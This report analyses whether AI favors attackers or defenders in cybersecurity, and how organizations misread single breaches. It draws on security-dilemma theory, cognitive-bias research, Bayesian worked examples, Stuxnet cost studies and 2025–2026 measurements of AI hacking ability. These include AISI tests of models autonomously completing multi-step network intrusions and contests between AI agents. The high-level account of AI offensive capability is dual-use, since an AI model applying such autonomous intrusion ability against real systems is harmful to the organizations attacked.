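# How Being Attacked Shapes What Organizations Believe About AI, Offense and Defense

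## What the offense-defense balance is, and how much one attack should change a belief about it

The offense-defense balance measures how difficult or rewarding a successful attack is compared with a successful defense, for given opponents and a given technology. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why war is more likely in some periods than in others. Computer security specialists later borrowed it and now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) helps attackers or defenders more. AI can write convincing fraudulent emails and find flaws in programs, but it can also filter those emails and repair those flaws. Companies that buy AI, laboratories that build it and governments that regulate it all act on some view of which side it helps more, usually without having measured the effect.

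Suppose criminals break into a mid-sized company, copy customer records and halt operations for a week. Investigators tell the board that a chatbot probably wrote the emails that let the intruders in. The directors had no firm opinion about AI before the attack, but a month later they agree that AI favors attackers, and they plan accordingly. They may have learned something, since an attack is evidence about how easy attacking is. Or the attack's salience may have swayed them, meaning that it drew their attention because it was vivid, close or recent, whatever its value as evidence. The board's minutes would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires a clear account of what the directors now believe and a standard for how much one breach should have changed their beliefs.

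### What the balance measures

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic statement of the offense-defense balance in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He wrote that offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split "easier" into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. The price of defense mostly affects arms races, while the advantage of striking first affects whether a crisis becomes a war.

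In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If overcoming $1 million of defenses takes $3 million of attacking forces, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio favors the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann assumed both sides use their forces as well as possible, so blunders don't affect the ratio.

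The phrase "offense has the advantage" is ambiguous. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) thought that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he called a period "offense dominant" when attack was merely easier than usual. He explains this in a footnote, and a reader who misses it will think he meant that attack was easier than defense.

Computer attacks fit these definitions badly, because intruders seldom want territory and the two sides seldom want the same thing. Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) therefore compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. Suppose a gang spends $50,000 on an intrusion, does $2 million of damage and collects $20,000. A comparison of costs alone would count this as a triumph for offense, but Slayton's would not, because the gang lost money. Even costs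 alone do not always favor offense. Slayton found that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably cost its makers more than it cost Iran.

In her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton also argued that the offense-defense balance is meaningful only for specific operations with specific goals, between specific adversaries. A balance "in cyberspace" is an average over cases that may have little in common. For example, a bank with a round-the-clock security team faces a different balance against the same criminal than a dental practice without a security team.

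Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected more meanings from the literature: the temptation to attack, the extent of the damage, the power to coerce, and the daily nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He doubted that anyone could or should combine them into one number. Using spending figures would not solve the problem, because estimates of an offensive operation's cost vary by six orders of magnitude.

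### Who is winning, and what AI has changed

Whether attackers have the advantage today is a separate question from whether AI has increased that advantage, and one answer can favor attackers while the other favors defenders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank once had to spend $5 to offset each $1 attackers spent, and now spends $3 because AI software does the tedious part of its monitoring. Attackers still have the advantage, but AI has reduced it.

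The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took nearly this position in September 2025 (CNAS, 2025). It argued that attackers had long held structural advantages, because defenders must secure a vast surface while an attacker need succeed only once, but that AI had on balance helped defenders by letting them work at scale and respond in real time. It also warned policymakers against assuming that this would last, and models have become considerably more capable since.

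Lohn also focused more on how AI would change the balance than on where the balance stands. He gathered nine standard arguments that offense has the advantage in computer conflict, nine that defense has it, and 48 further propositions about the nature of such conflict, then asked how better AI would affect each one. He identified 44 expected effects but reached no overall verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October 2025 update to a scientific assessment that governments had commissioned, also left the direction open. Defenders must find and patch every critical flaw because an attacker needs only one. But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders have a chance to catch the intruder at each step.

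Attackers and defenders often use the same tools, which makes the change even harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* pointed out that software for detecting vulnerabilities helps whoever runs it first. A defensive product can therefore help attackers carry out the attacks it was built to stop.

A breach is much stronger evidence about the level of the balance than about how AI has changed it. Criminals broke into companies before they had AI, so to judge the change, the directors in the example would need to know how this attack would have gone without AI. They can't observe that. They can only compare breach rates over time, or across attackers and defenders who use AI to different degrees, and one incident doesn't provide either comparison.

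### Why a mistaken belief can do harm

Jervis cared about the balance because of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and block any rival's trade, whatever Britain intended. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, wrote that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When defense has the advantage and is recognizable as defense, everyone can be fairly safe at once.

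Most companies do not face this dilemma, but governments do. Jervis remarked that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, and a firm that patches its servers is in the same position. A state that thinks offense dominates may keep software flaws secret for later attacks instead of getting them fixed. As Slayton observed, this leaves its own hospitals and power grids exposed to anyone else who finds those flaws. When the state probes foreign networks, even as a precaution, the other side sees it as preparation for an attack.

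The belief does not have to be true for this to happen. "Decision makers act in terms of the vulnerability they feel," Jervis wrote, and that feeling can differ from the facts. Van Evera went further, arguing that states behave as if offense is strong whenever they think it is, and he judged that offense dominance is more often imagined than real. Both men were writing about states and armies. It is an open question whether company boards also overestimate the strength of offense, though the psychology of judgment gives some reason to expect it.

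### How vivid events distort estimates

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a demonstration described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged which sex had more names on it. Each time, they wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. The habit usually serves people well, because common things are easier to recall, but it misleads when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Watching a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire does. Seeing an overturned car makes accidents seem likelier for a while, and the temporary nature of that effect will matter later in this report. Tversky and Kahneman offered the fire and car examples as everyday observations,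 not experimental results.

Their work on base rates is more relevant to the decisions company leaders make. A base rate is how often an event occurs in the whole relevant group, before anyone knows anything about the particular case. Tversky and Kahneman told some subjects that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. With no further information, people used these proportions correctly. Then the subjects read a short sketch of "Dick", a married man of 30, able and well liked, which gave no clue to his profession. They now ignored the proportions and put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever mix they had been told. The story of how intruders got into one company can likewise lead people to ignore the breach statistics for its industry.

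People can also overrate the evidence in a small, striking sample and underrate it in a large, less striking one. Imagine an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one color, red or white, and the rest are the other. One person draws four red balls and one white, and another draws twelve red and eight white. The first result supports odds of 8 to 1 that the urn is mainly red, and the second supports odds of 16 to 1. Yet most people find the first result stronger evidence, because 80% red is more striking than 60%. People's estimates also fell well short of the correct odds, so their errors are not all overreactions.

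Subjects in an experiment preferred betting that they would succeed at seven steps in a row, each with a 90% chance, to betting that they would succeed at least once in seven tries, each with a 10% chance. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 52%. Applied to computer security, this suggests that people overrate an intruder's chance of getting through a long chain of steps and underrate the chance that at least one of many small weaknesses will let the intruder in. They could therefore overestimate or underestimate an attacker, depending on whether they picture an attack as a chain of steps or as many separate tries.

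Much of this research used puzzles about urns and character sketches, and none of it studied directors thinking about AI. But Tversky and Kahneman found that trained researchers make similar errors when they think intuitively, so expertise alone is weak protection against them.

Checking whether someone's judgments are good requires a record of them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. For example, events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside about 30% of them.

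*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the usual measure of forecast accuracy, now called the Brier score, for weather forecasting. In the form common today, it is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a breach a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it does not, while one who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way. If breaches happen in 20% of years, a forecaster who always gives 20% will average 0.16 and one who always gives 30% will average 0.17, so it takes a long record to tell them apart. The claim that "AI favors attackers" cannot be scored until someone turns it into predictions that can come out right or wrong.

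### What one breach is worth

Probability theory provides a standard for how much one attack should change a belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's chance of a serious breach in a given year is 30% if AI has shifted the balance toward attackers and 20% if it has not. The directors initially think there is a 50% chance that it has.

Under Bayes' rule, we revise a belief by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For a breach, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Even odds become 1.5 to 1, a modest rise in probability from 50% to 60%. Directors who go from undecided to certain have changed their belief much more than one breach justifies.

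A year without a breach is also evidence. Its probability is 0.70 if AI has shifted the balance and 0.80 if it has not, so the ratio is 0.875, and one quiet year lowers the directors' belief in a shift from 50% to about 47%. People overlook quiet years because each has a small effect, but the effects add up. After one breach and three quiet years, the odds are 1.5 × 0.875³, or about 1.005, so the directors should be back almost exactly at 50%, while a board that revises its view only after a breach would still be at 60%.

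| The company's history | Belief if every year counts | Belief if only breaches count |
|---|---|---|
| One breach | 60% | 60% |
| One quiet year | 47% | 50% |
| One breach, three quiet years | 50% | 60% |
| Four breaches, sixteen quiet years | 37% | 84% |

The last row shows four breaches in twenty years, exactly the rate to expect if AI has not shifted the balance. A board that counts every year leans toward that conclusion, putting the probability of a shift at 37%. If the board counts only breaches, it reaches 84% and can never lower that figure, because it doesn't treat quiet years as evidence. Directors can make this mistake without panicking or giving vivid attacks too much weight. They may weigh each breach correctly and still ignore the years without one.

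At these rates, even a board that reasoned perfectly would typically need about a century of its own company's records to move from 50% to 95% confidence in the right answer. A thousand companies would supply more evidence than that in one year. If AI has shifted the balance, about 300 of them should be breached that year, compared with about 200 if it hasn't. Chance would rarely move either count by more than 45. A count of 300 would favor the shift by more than a trillion to one, and even a count of 260, between the two predictions, would favor it by about 740 to one.

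Real-world evidence would be weaker than these odds suggest. The arithmetic treats the companies as independent, but one flaw in a widely used product can let attackers into a hundred of them in a week. It also treats 0.30 and 0.20 as known and assumes that only AI could move the rate from one to the other. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), a study of cyber incidents, gives reason to doubt that last assumption. It finds that about 3,000 significant incidents become public each quarter, a 650% increase over 15 years, and that a given organization's annual probability of an incident has almost quadrupled since 2008. Most of those years came before the chatbots. A breach rate can rise for many reasons, so a pooled count is much stronger evidence that the rate rose than that AI caused the rise.

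One pair of probabilities also doesn't fit every firm. Relative to their numbers, the largest corporations suffer incidents at 620 times the rate of smaller businesses, and the Cyentia Institute cautions that estimates based on industry-wide averages can misstate the exposure of many organizations. For a firm that has an incident almost every year, a year without one is more informative than a year with one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a giant firm has a 95% chance of an incident each year if AI has shifted the balance and a 90% chance if it has not. If its board is 50% confident that AI has shifted the balance, an incident should raise that to 51%, while a year without one should lower it to 33%.

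The example has so far used only the fact of a breach, but the details may be much stronger evidence. Investigators might establish that an AI system ran the whole intrusion without human help. If that finding is ten times as likely when AI has shifted the balance as when it has not, the directors should raise their belief in a shift from 50% to 91% on this one case. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations turn infrequent events into interpretations of history, and studying a single case closely is one respectable way to do it. They also pointed out that an organization needs its members both to agree on what happened and to be right about it, and that these needs can conflict. Board members meeting after a crisis are under heavy pressure to agree. In many incidents, the evidence that AI took part is also thin. Victims infer it from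 fluent emails or the speed of the attack, but skilled people can produce both without AI.

Once investigators publish detailed evidence of this kind, a competitor can learn as much about AI from it as the victim did. If the victim changes its mind and a competitor that has read the same account does not, then either the victim knows something it has not shared or it changed its mind because it experienced the attack.

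### Attacks that nobody counts

The benchmark assumes that a company sees what happens to it. In practice, observation is selective, because successful attacks come to light while blocked or abandoned ones go unrecorded. Political scientists have argued over how much this distorts the evidence. Brandon Valeriano, reviewing Slayton's article, held that breaches are public enough to yield good data on the odds of success. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, replied that some breaches are public, but companies and governments have many reasons to hide others, and successful intruders rarely reveal their earlier failures. When she asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's annual defense exercise how many attempts it took to get in, he told her that the organizers didn't count, because sorting the activity into "attempts" would distract the people making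 them.

Hidden breaches make attackers look weaker than they are, while unseen failures make them look stronger. An individual company is mostly misled in the second way, because it eventually learns of many of its own breaches but rarely learns of criminals who considered attacking it and gave up. Suppose attackers made 1,000 attempts on an industry one year and succeeded 10 times, then made 3,000 the next year and succeeded 15 times. Breaches rose by half, but the attackers' success rate fell by half, from 1% to 0.5%. Someone who sees only the breaches will conclude that defense is failing. Even the full figures would not quite settle whether the balance has shifted toward defense. If AI has made each attempt nearly free, the balance may still favor attackers despite their lower success rate, at least under a definition that counts cost.

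Companies also mistake their own weakness for a fact about the technology. To see how much this can matter, we can divide the companies in the earlier example into two equal groups, one with weak defenses and one with sound ones. The directors do not know which group their company is in.

| Invented chance of a breach in a year | AI has shifted the balance | AI has not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses | 0.45 | 0.35 |
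| Sound defenses | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The columns still average 0.30 and 0.20, so a breach still moves belief about AI from 50% to 60%. But it moves the directors' belief that their own defenses are weak from 50% to 80%, so it is mainly evidence about the company. If an audit then finds a server that nobody had updated for two years, belief about AI should fall to 56%. If the audit finds the defenses in good order, it should rise to 75%. A board that reaches its conclusion about AI before the audit comes in lacks the most informative evidence.

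Slayton's work suggests that the server is the more common explanation. She attributed most of the apparent advantage of offense to the attackers' simpler goals and to "the defense's poor management". Her definition counts a company's skill as part of the balance, so its directors could truthfully say that attackers have the advantage over their company. It doesn't follow that AI favors attackers. A larger security budget after a breach also reveals little about what a company thinks of AI, because directors who now put an 80% chance on their own defenses being weak have good reason to spend more, whatever they think of the technology.

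### Telling learning from salience

A single board's minutes can't show whether an event changed beliefs through salience or through learning, but the two explanations predict different patterns across many organizations. If salience is the cause, organizations that were near the event but whose own risk had not changed should also react. The economists Olivier Dessaint and Adrien Matray looked for this reaction among firms near hurricane damage. The effect of salience should also fade as the memory does, and later events of the same kind should startle people less. If organizations are learning, the change in belief should last, and its size should depend on how much information the event provided.

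Each of these signs can also appear when an organization is updating its beliefs correctly. A neighbor that uses the same software as the victim has learned something about its own risk. Belief should also fade somewhat after an attack. In the worked example it should fall from 60% to 57%, then 53%, then 50% over three quiet years, so only a faster decline points to salience. Repeated attacks should move the percentage by less each time, from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, even though each multiplies the odds by the same 1.5. A single sign is therefore weak evidence of salience, and the case is strongest when several appear together and the size of the reaction is unrelated to the evidence.

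| | If salience drives the change | If learning drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Who reacts | Victims, and also those merely nearby whose risk is the same as before | Anyone who received the information, near or far |
| How long it lasts | Fades with memory, faster than quiet years justify | Lasts until contrary evidence arrives |
| Repeated attacks | Each has less effect as the shock wears off | Each comparable attack multiplies the odds by about the same amount |
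| Size of the reaction | Follows how vivid, close and recent the attack was | Follows how much likelier the attack was under one hypothesis than the other |

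## Whether AI has helped attackers or defenders more: the measurements

We can call a board's belief about AI biased only if we know what the evidence supports. Nobody has measured AI's effect on the offense-defense balance as a whole, but researchers have measured parts of it. They have estimated what a famous attack cost each side, run contests between AI agents, tested how well new models break into computers, and timed how soon criminals exploit a new flaw. By late 2026 these measurements left little doubt that AI is good at attacking computers. Whether it helps attackers more than defenders is much less clear, and the answer probably differs between a company that fixes flaws in its software within days and one that takes months.

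### What one attack cost each side

Slayton's study of Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, is one of the few attempts to estimate the costs to both sides of a real computer attack. She put the attackers' spending at hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's at only tens of millions. Intelligence was a major expense for the attackers. To damage the centrifuges, they had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Slayton explained in her brief for International Security that computers don't generally hold that kind of knowledge, so human spies had to collect it. Both sides otherwise spent mainly on skilled labor, such as the hackers who found previously unknown flaws and the administrators who ran Iran's systems.

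Slayton also estimated that each side appeared to value Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so she thought it unlikely that either was fixated on costs. Stuxnet set the program back by less than three months, and she judged it relatively ineffective. Even so, at that valuation a full three months would be worth $2.5 billion, several times what the attackers spent. This calculation is too crude to settle whether Stuxnet was worthwhile, but it illustrates how an attack can be worth carrying out even when it costs more than the defense.

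Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, had estimated the costs of the same attack and reached the opposite result. He put the attackers' costs at $4.7 million and Iran's at $34.3 million, or about $7 of defense for each $1 of offense. The two studies roughly agree on Iran's costs, so nearly all the disagreement is about the attackers' costs. Malone included ten programmers on US government salaries for four years, their computing, one $20,000 centrifuge for testing, and a 25% surcharge for secrecy, but not the spying.

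Malone's other case was the 2007 attack on Estonia, in which hijacked computers flooded the websites of the government, banks and newspapers with traffic. He estimated that the attackers paid $72,000 and the defenders $30.5 million, a ratio of 424 to 1. But the $72,000 paid for about four weeks of computer rental for one campaign, while the $30.5 million was roughly a year of security spending by the government and five companies, which also protected them against every other attack that year. Comparing a defender's whole budget with the price of a single attack makes attackers seem to have an enormous advantage, and a board could easily make that comparison after a breach.

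Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. It was an enormous operation against a hardened plant that had no outside network connection and was fairly cheap to secure. Slayton replied that researchers also study influential cases, and that many states want to cause physical damage through computers, as Stuxnet did. She added that her figures were order-of-magnitude estimates, and that she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are.

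Valeriano's objection is a good one for ordinary companies. Slayton herself wrote that breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap, while causing physical effects is much harder. A hospital can't conclude from Stuxnet that it can stop extortionists for less than they spend attacking it. The estimate also describes an attack from 2010, so it is evidence of where the balance between offense and defense stood then, but not of how AI has changed it. If AI replaces programmers more readily than spies, it should cut the cost of stealing data more than the cost of sabotaging a factory.

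### Why more effort on both sides can favor either

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that equal improvements need not cancel out. In their model, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Suppose a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then

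A × (N − D) / N.

With 100 flaws and equally capable sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker to use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Once both find more than half, further progress by both leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws, because the defender has closed so many. The same AI tool could therefore help attackers if it takes both sides from 10 flaws to 50, and help defenders if it takes them from 50 to 90. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can concentrate on gaps in the line until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front.

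The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that the two sides find flaws independently of each other. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If programmers add flaws faster than defenders remove them, the defender may never reach the favorable end of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run, they expected it to favor defense decisively if defenders could find a large majority of their flaws and do so faster than new ones appeared.

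Nobody knows where real software belongs in this table. Garfinkel and Dafoe cited a claim by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers are unlikely to have found the same one. That would put software near the top of the table, where more searching helps attackers. The best analysis they knew of supported his claim but was not conclusive. That analysis dates from 2017, when human testers still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed.

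### How AI could change the contest

Searching for flaws is only one way AI could affect attack and defense, and Lohn sorted his forty-four expected effects of AI into several groups. One group covers changes to the digital ecosystem, where AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complicated ones. Another covers hardening, since AI may help designers build systems with fewer weaknesses. Faster discovery of flaws could help either side.

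Lohn's starting arguments suggest other ways AI could help attackers. Defenders have traditionally benefited from the time attacks take, which gives them a chance to notice. An AI agent that does a week's work in an hour would erode that advantage. Defenders also have more bureaucracy, so a bank may need weeks to approve a fix that a model could write in minutes.

Reliability could matter even more. A failed attempt usually does attackers little harm, while defenders must keep their services running. An agent that makes a serious mistake one time in five might still be useful to an attacker, but no hospital would let it reconfigure the computers in its intensive care unit. Unreliable AI should therefore help attackers more, and defenders should have more to gain as it becomes reliable. Lohn considered several levels of AI separately, from the systems available when he wrote to reliable, independent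 agents and then expert-level AI. He also distinguished models whose developers control access from models that anyone can copy, because controlled access could let defenders use a new capability first.

Lohn called his evaluations preliminary and uncertain. They help identify what to measure, but counting the effects on each side would not show which side gains more, because one large effect can outweigh many small ones.

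### Why organizations that patch slowly may lose

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argued that the usual debate about AI overlooks "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches, the repairs that software makers release. Such firms are common. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cited, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

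Many of these companies have escaped serious attacks because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacking a small manufacturer brings in $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, so nobody does it. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the manufacturer's defenses are no worse than before. Murphy and Stone expected AI to lower costs in this way, let less skilled people attack, and make culprits harder to identify.

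They also expected attackers to turn published flaws into working attacks faster. Old cases show how much time slow organizations have given attackers. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice the intrusion for 76 days. It had a security staff, and an audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how it managed patches.

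Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the defender closes every flaw it finds, but it can be extended to such a company. Suppose the company installs only half of the available repairs. If attackers and defenders each find 10 of 100 flaws, attackers can use about 9.5 against this company. If each side finds 90, attackers can use about 50, compared with 9 against a company that installs every repair. The slow company never reaches the turning point, so it becomes less safe whenever both sides get equally better at finding flaws, even while its well-run competitors become safer.

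Slow companies get some of the benefits automatically. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a database engine, and the flaw was fixed before the new version was released, so users had nothing to install. Customers of large cloud and phone companies benefit similarly. Murphy and Stone accepted this but pointed out that many firms also depend on custom software, which no outside supplier will repair for them.

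Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the change, but it doesn't establish how large that change is. The cases they describe happened before attackers had capable AI. A direct test would compare the breach rates of fast and slow patchers before and after AI became widely available to criminals, but their paper doesn't make that comparison.

### What happened when AI systems competed

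Valeriano suggested that exercises could provide the odds of a successful attack, but Slayton doubted it, partly because nobody counted the attempts. Attempts by AI agents can be counted, because software can log every command the agents issue, but exercises with them are still artificial.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 hacking matches, each lasting 15 minutes, between two teams of AI agents. Both teams received identical computers with security flaws. One agent on each team attacked the opponent's computer while another defended its own team's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The defending agents had full administrator access, while the attacking agents knew only the other computer's network address. Across all the matches, there were 46 chances to attack and 46 to defend.

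| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent gets into the opponent's computer | 13 (28.3%) |
| The defending agent repairs at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| It repairs a flaw and services stay fully available | 11 (23.9%) |
| It does both and the opponent never gets in | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders did better than attackers on the loosest definition of defense, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defense on the two stricter definitions, which also required defenders to keep services running. They presented this as evidence against the claim that AI favors attackers.

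The conclusion that the two sides are equal is too strong. On the strictest definition, attackers succeeded 13 times and defenders 7. With only 46 teams, that difference could be luck, but this isn't evidence that the sides are equal. The definitions also bias the comparison in different ways. Intruders never entered 33 of the 46 computers, but a team received credit for keeping them out only if it had also repaired something. Sometimes the attacking agent simply failed to find a way in.

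Only 11 of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw also kept their services fully available, which may be the most informative result. Sometimes the defending agent broke something else. Only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner were won by capturing the opponent's flag files. These results fit the argument that unreliable AI handicaps defenders more than attackers. Two of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software used in the contest, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such software. Sonnet 4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

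The AI Cyber Challenge tested defense without an opponent. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Of the flaws the organizers had planted for the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, a price at which a software maker could afford to search its code continually.

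The contest results show that automated repair works on real programs, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic scenario requires. They don't show how many other flaws the systems missed, or how long thousands of companies would take to install the patches, the stage at which slow companies fall behind.

### How well models could attack by 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the clearest evidence about attack. Its testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each hacking task, then work out the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

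In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Six of the test's tasks would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure the limit of the models' abilities. AISI had also restricted how much text the models could process, so the results understated what they could do.

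Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found similar growth. It tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated that offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Earlier results now look modest. The main finding of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was that models could complete apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

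AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed another simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The model started with access to these networks, which were small and undefended. AISI said it was adding active defenses to future versions of the simulations.

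These results are strong evidence of offensive ability, and developers have since released more capable models. The results are much weaker evidence about the balance between offense and defense, because defenders also have to find weaknesses before they can repair them. AISI noted that defenders had reported significant advances in using the same recent models to find flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, both A and D have grown quickly, and we don't know whether software has passed the turning point.

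Developers can restrict their most capable models to trusted users, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it unsupervised. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. If defenders get the closed models first, they have roughly 4 to 7 months to find and repair flaws before criminals can freely use similar tools. A company that installs patches within two weeks can use most of that time, but one that takes almost five months, as Equifax did, could lose most or all of it.

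### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

Records of real attacks aren't artificial in the way tests are, but they rarely show what AI contributed. One common measure is the time to exploit, the number of days from a patch's release to attackers' first use of the flaw. Google's investigators put the average at 63 days in 2018, as reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. According to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026*, it has fallen to an estimated minus 7 days, which means that attackers used a flaw an average of a week before its patch came out.

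Patching can still be useful when the average is negative, because most attacks may still come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 10 days after their patches and a fourth 58 days before its patch. The average is minus 7 days, but a company that patches within a week is safe from three of the four. The measure also covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't show whether they exploit a larger share of all flaws than before. Part of the fall since 2018 may have nothing to do with AI, since chatbots that could write usable code arrived only around the end of 2022.

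Rapid7, a security company, measured a different interval, from the publication of a flaw to its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Rapid7, which sells protection against the threat it describes, attributed the attackers' speed to AI and automation. But the interval would also shrink if investigators noticed attacks sooner or officials updated the list faster.

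Whatever the cause, the shorter interval puts slow organizations at greater risk. Half of the flaws on the list were added within five days of their publication, so even a British company that keeps to a two-week patching policy would often be late, and most British companies have no such policy. Yet speed is only part of the problem. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026 Report* attributes the vast majority of breaches to persistent systemic failures, which it lists separately from new AI-driven threats.

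Counts of attacks are even harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. If criminals carried out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and defenders detected 400 in the first and 600 in the second, the record would show a 50% increase although the number of attacks had not changed. If AI monitoring software had caused the improvement in detection, AI would appear to have helped attackers when it had actually helped defenders. The report concluded that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI.

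### Whom the evidence favors

Much of that uncertainty comes from asking about everyone at once. For particular organizations and tasks, the evidence is often more definite.

| Situation | Side the evidence favors | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A company with old, custom or slowly patched software, now and for the next few years | Attackers | Fairly firm on direction, because attackers exploit flaws sooner and AI lowers their costs; nobody has measured the size |
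| A large software maker that searches and repairs its own code, over the longer run | Defenders | Plausible from the model and the DARPA contest, provided repairs outpace new flaws |
| A small network with no active defenders, once the intruder is inside | Attackers | Firm on what AI can do; it reveals little about well-defended networks |
| AI agents attacking and defending the same kind of computer | Neither clearly | Weak: 46 teams and a model from 2025 |
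| Sabotage of well-protected machinery | Defenders, on cost alone | Weak: one disputed case from before capable AI |

The answer depends as much on the time span as on the type of organization. When a model suddenly gets better at finding flaws, years of old mistakes become easier to find, but fixes take time to write and install. Attackers could therefore gain for a while even if defenders eventually come out ahead. How long this lasts would depend mostly on how quickly organizations patch, and it might not end for those that never catch up.

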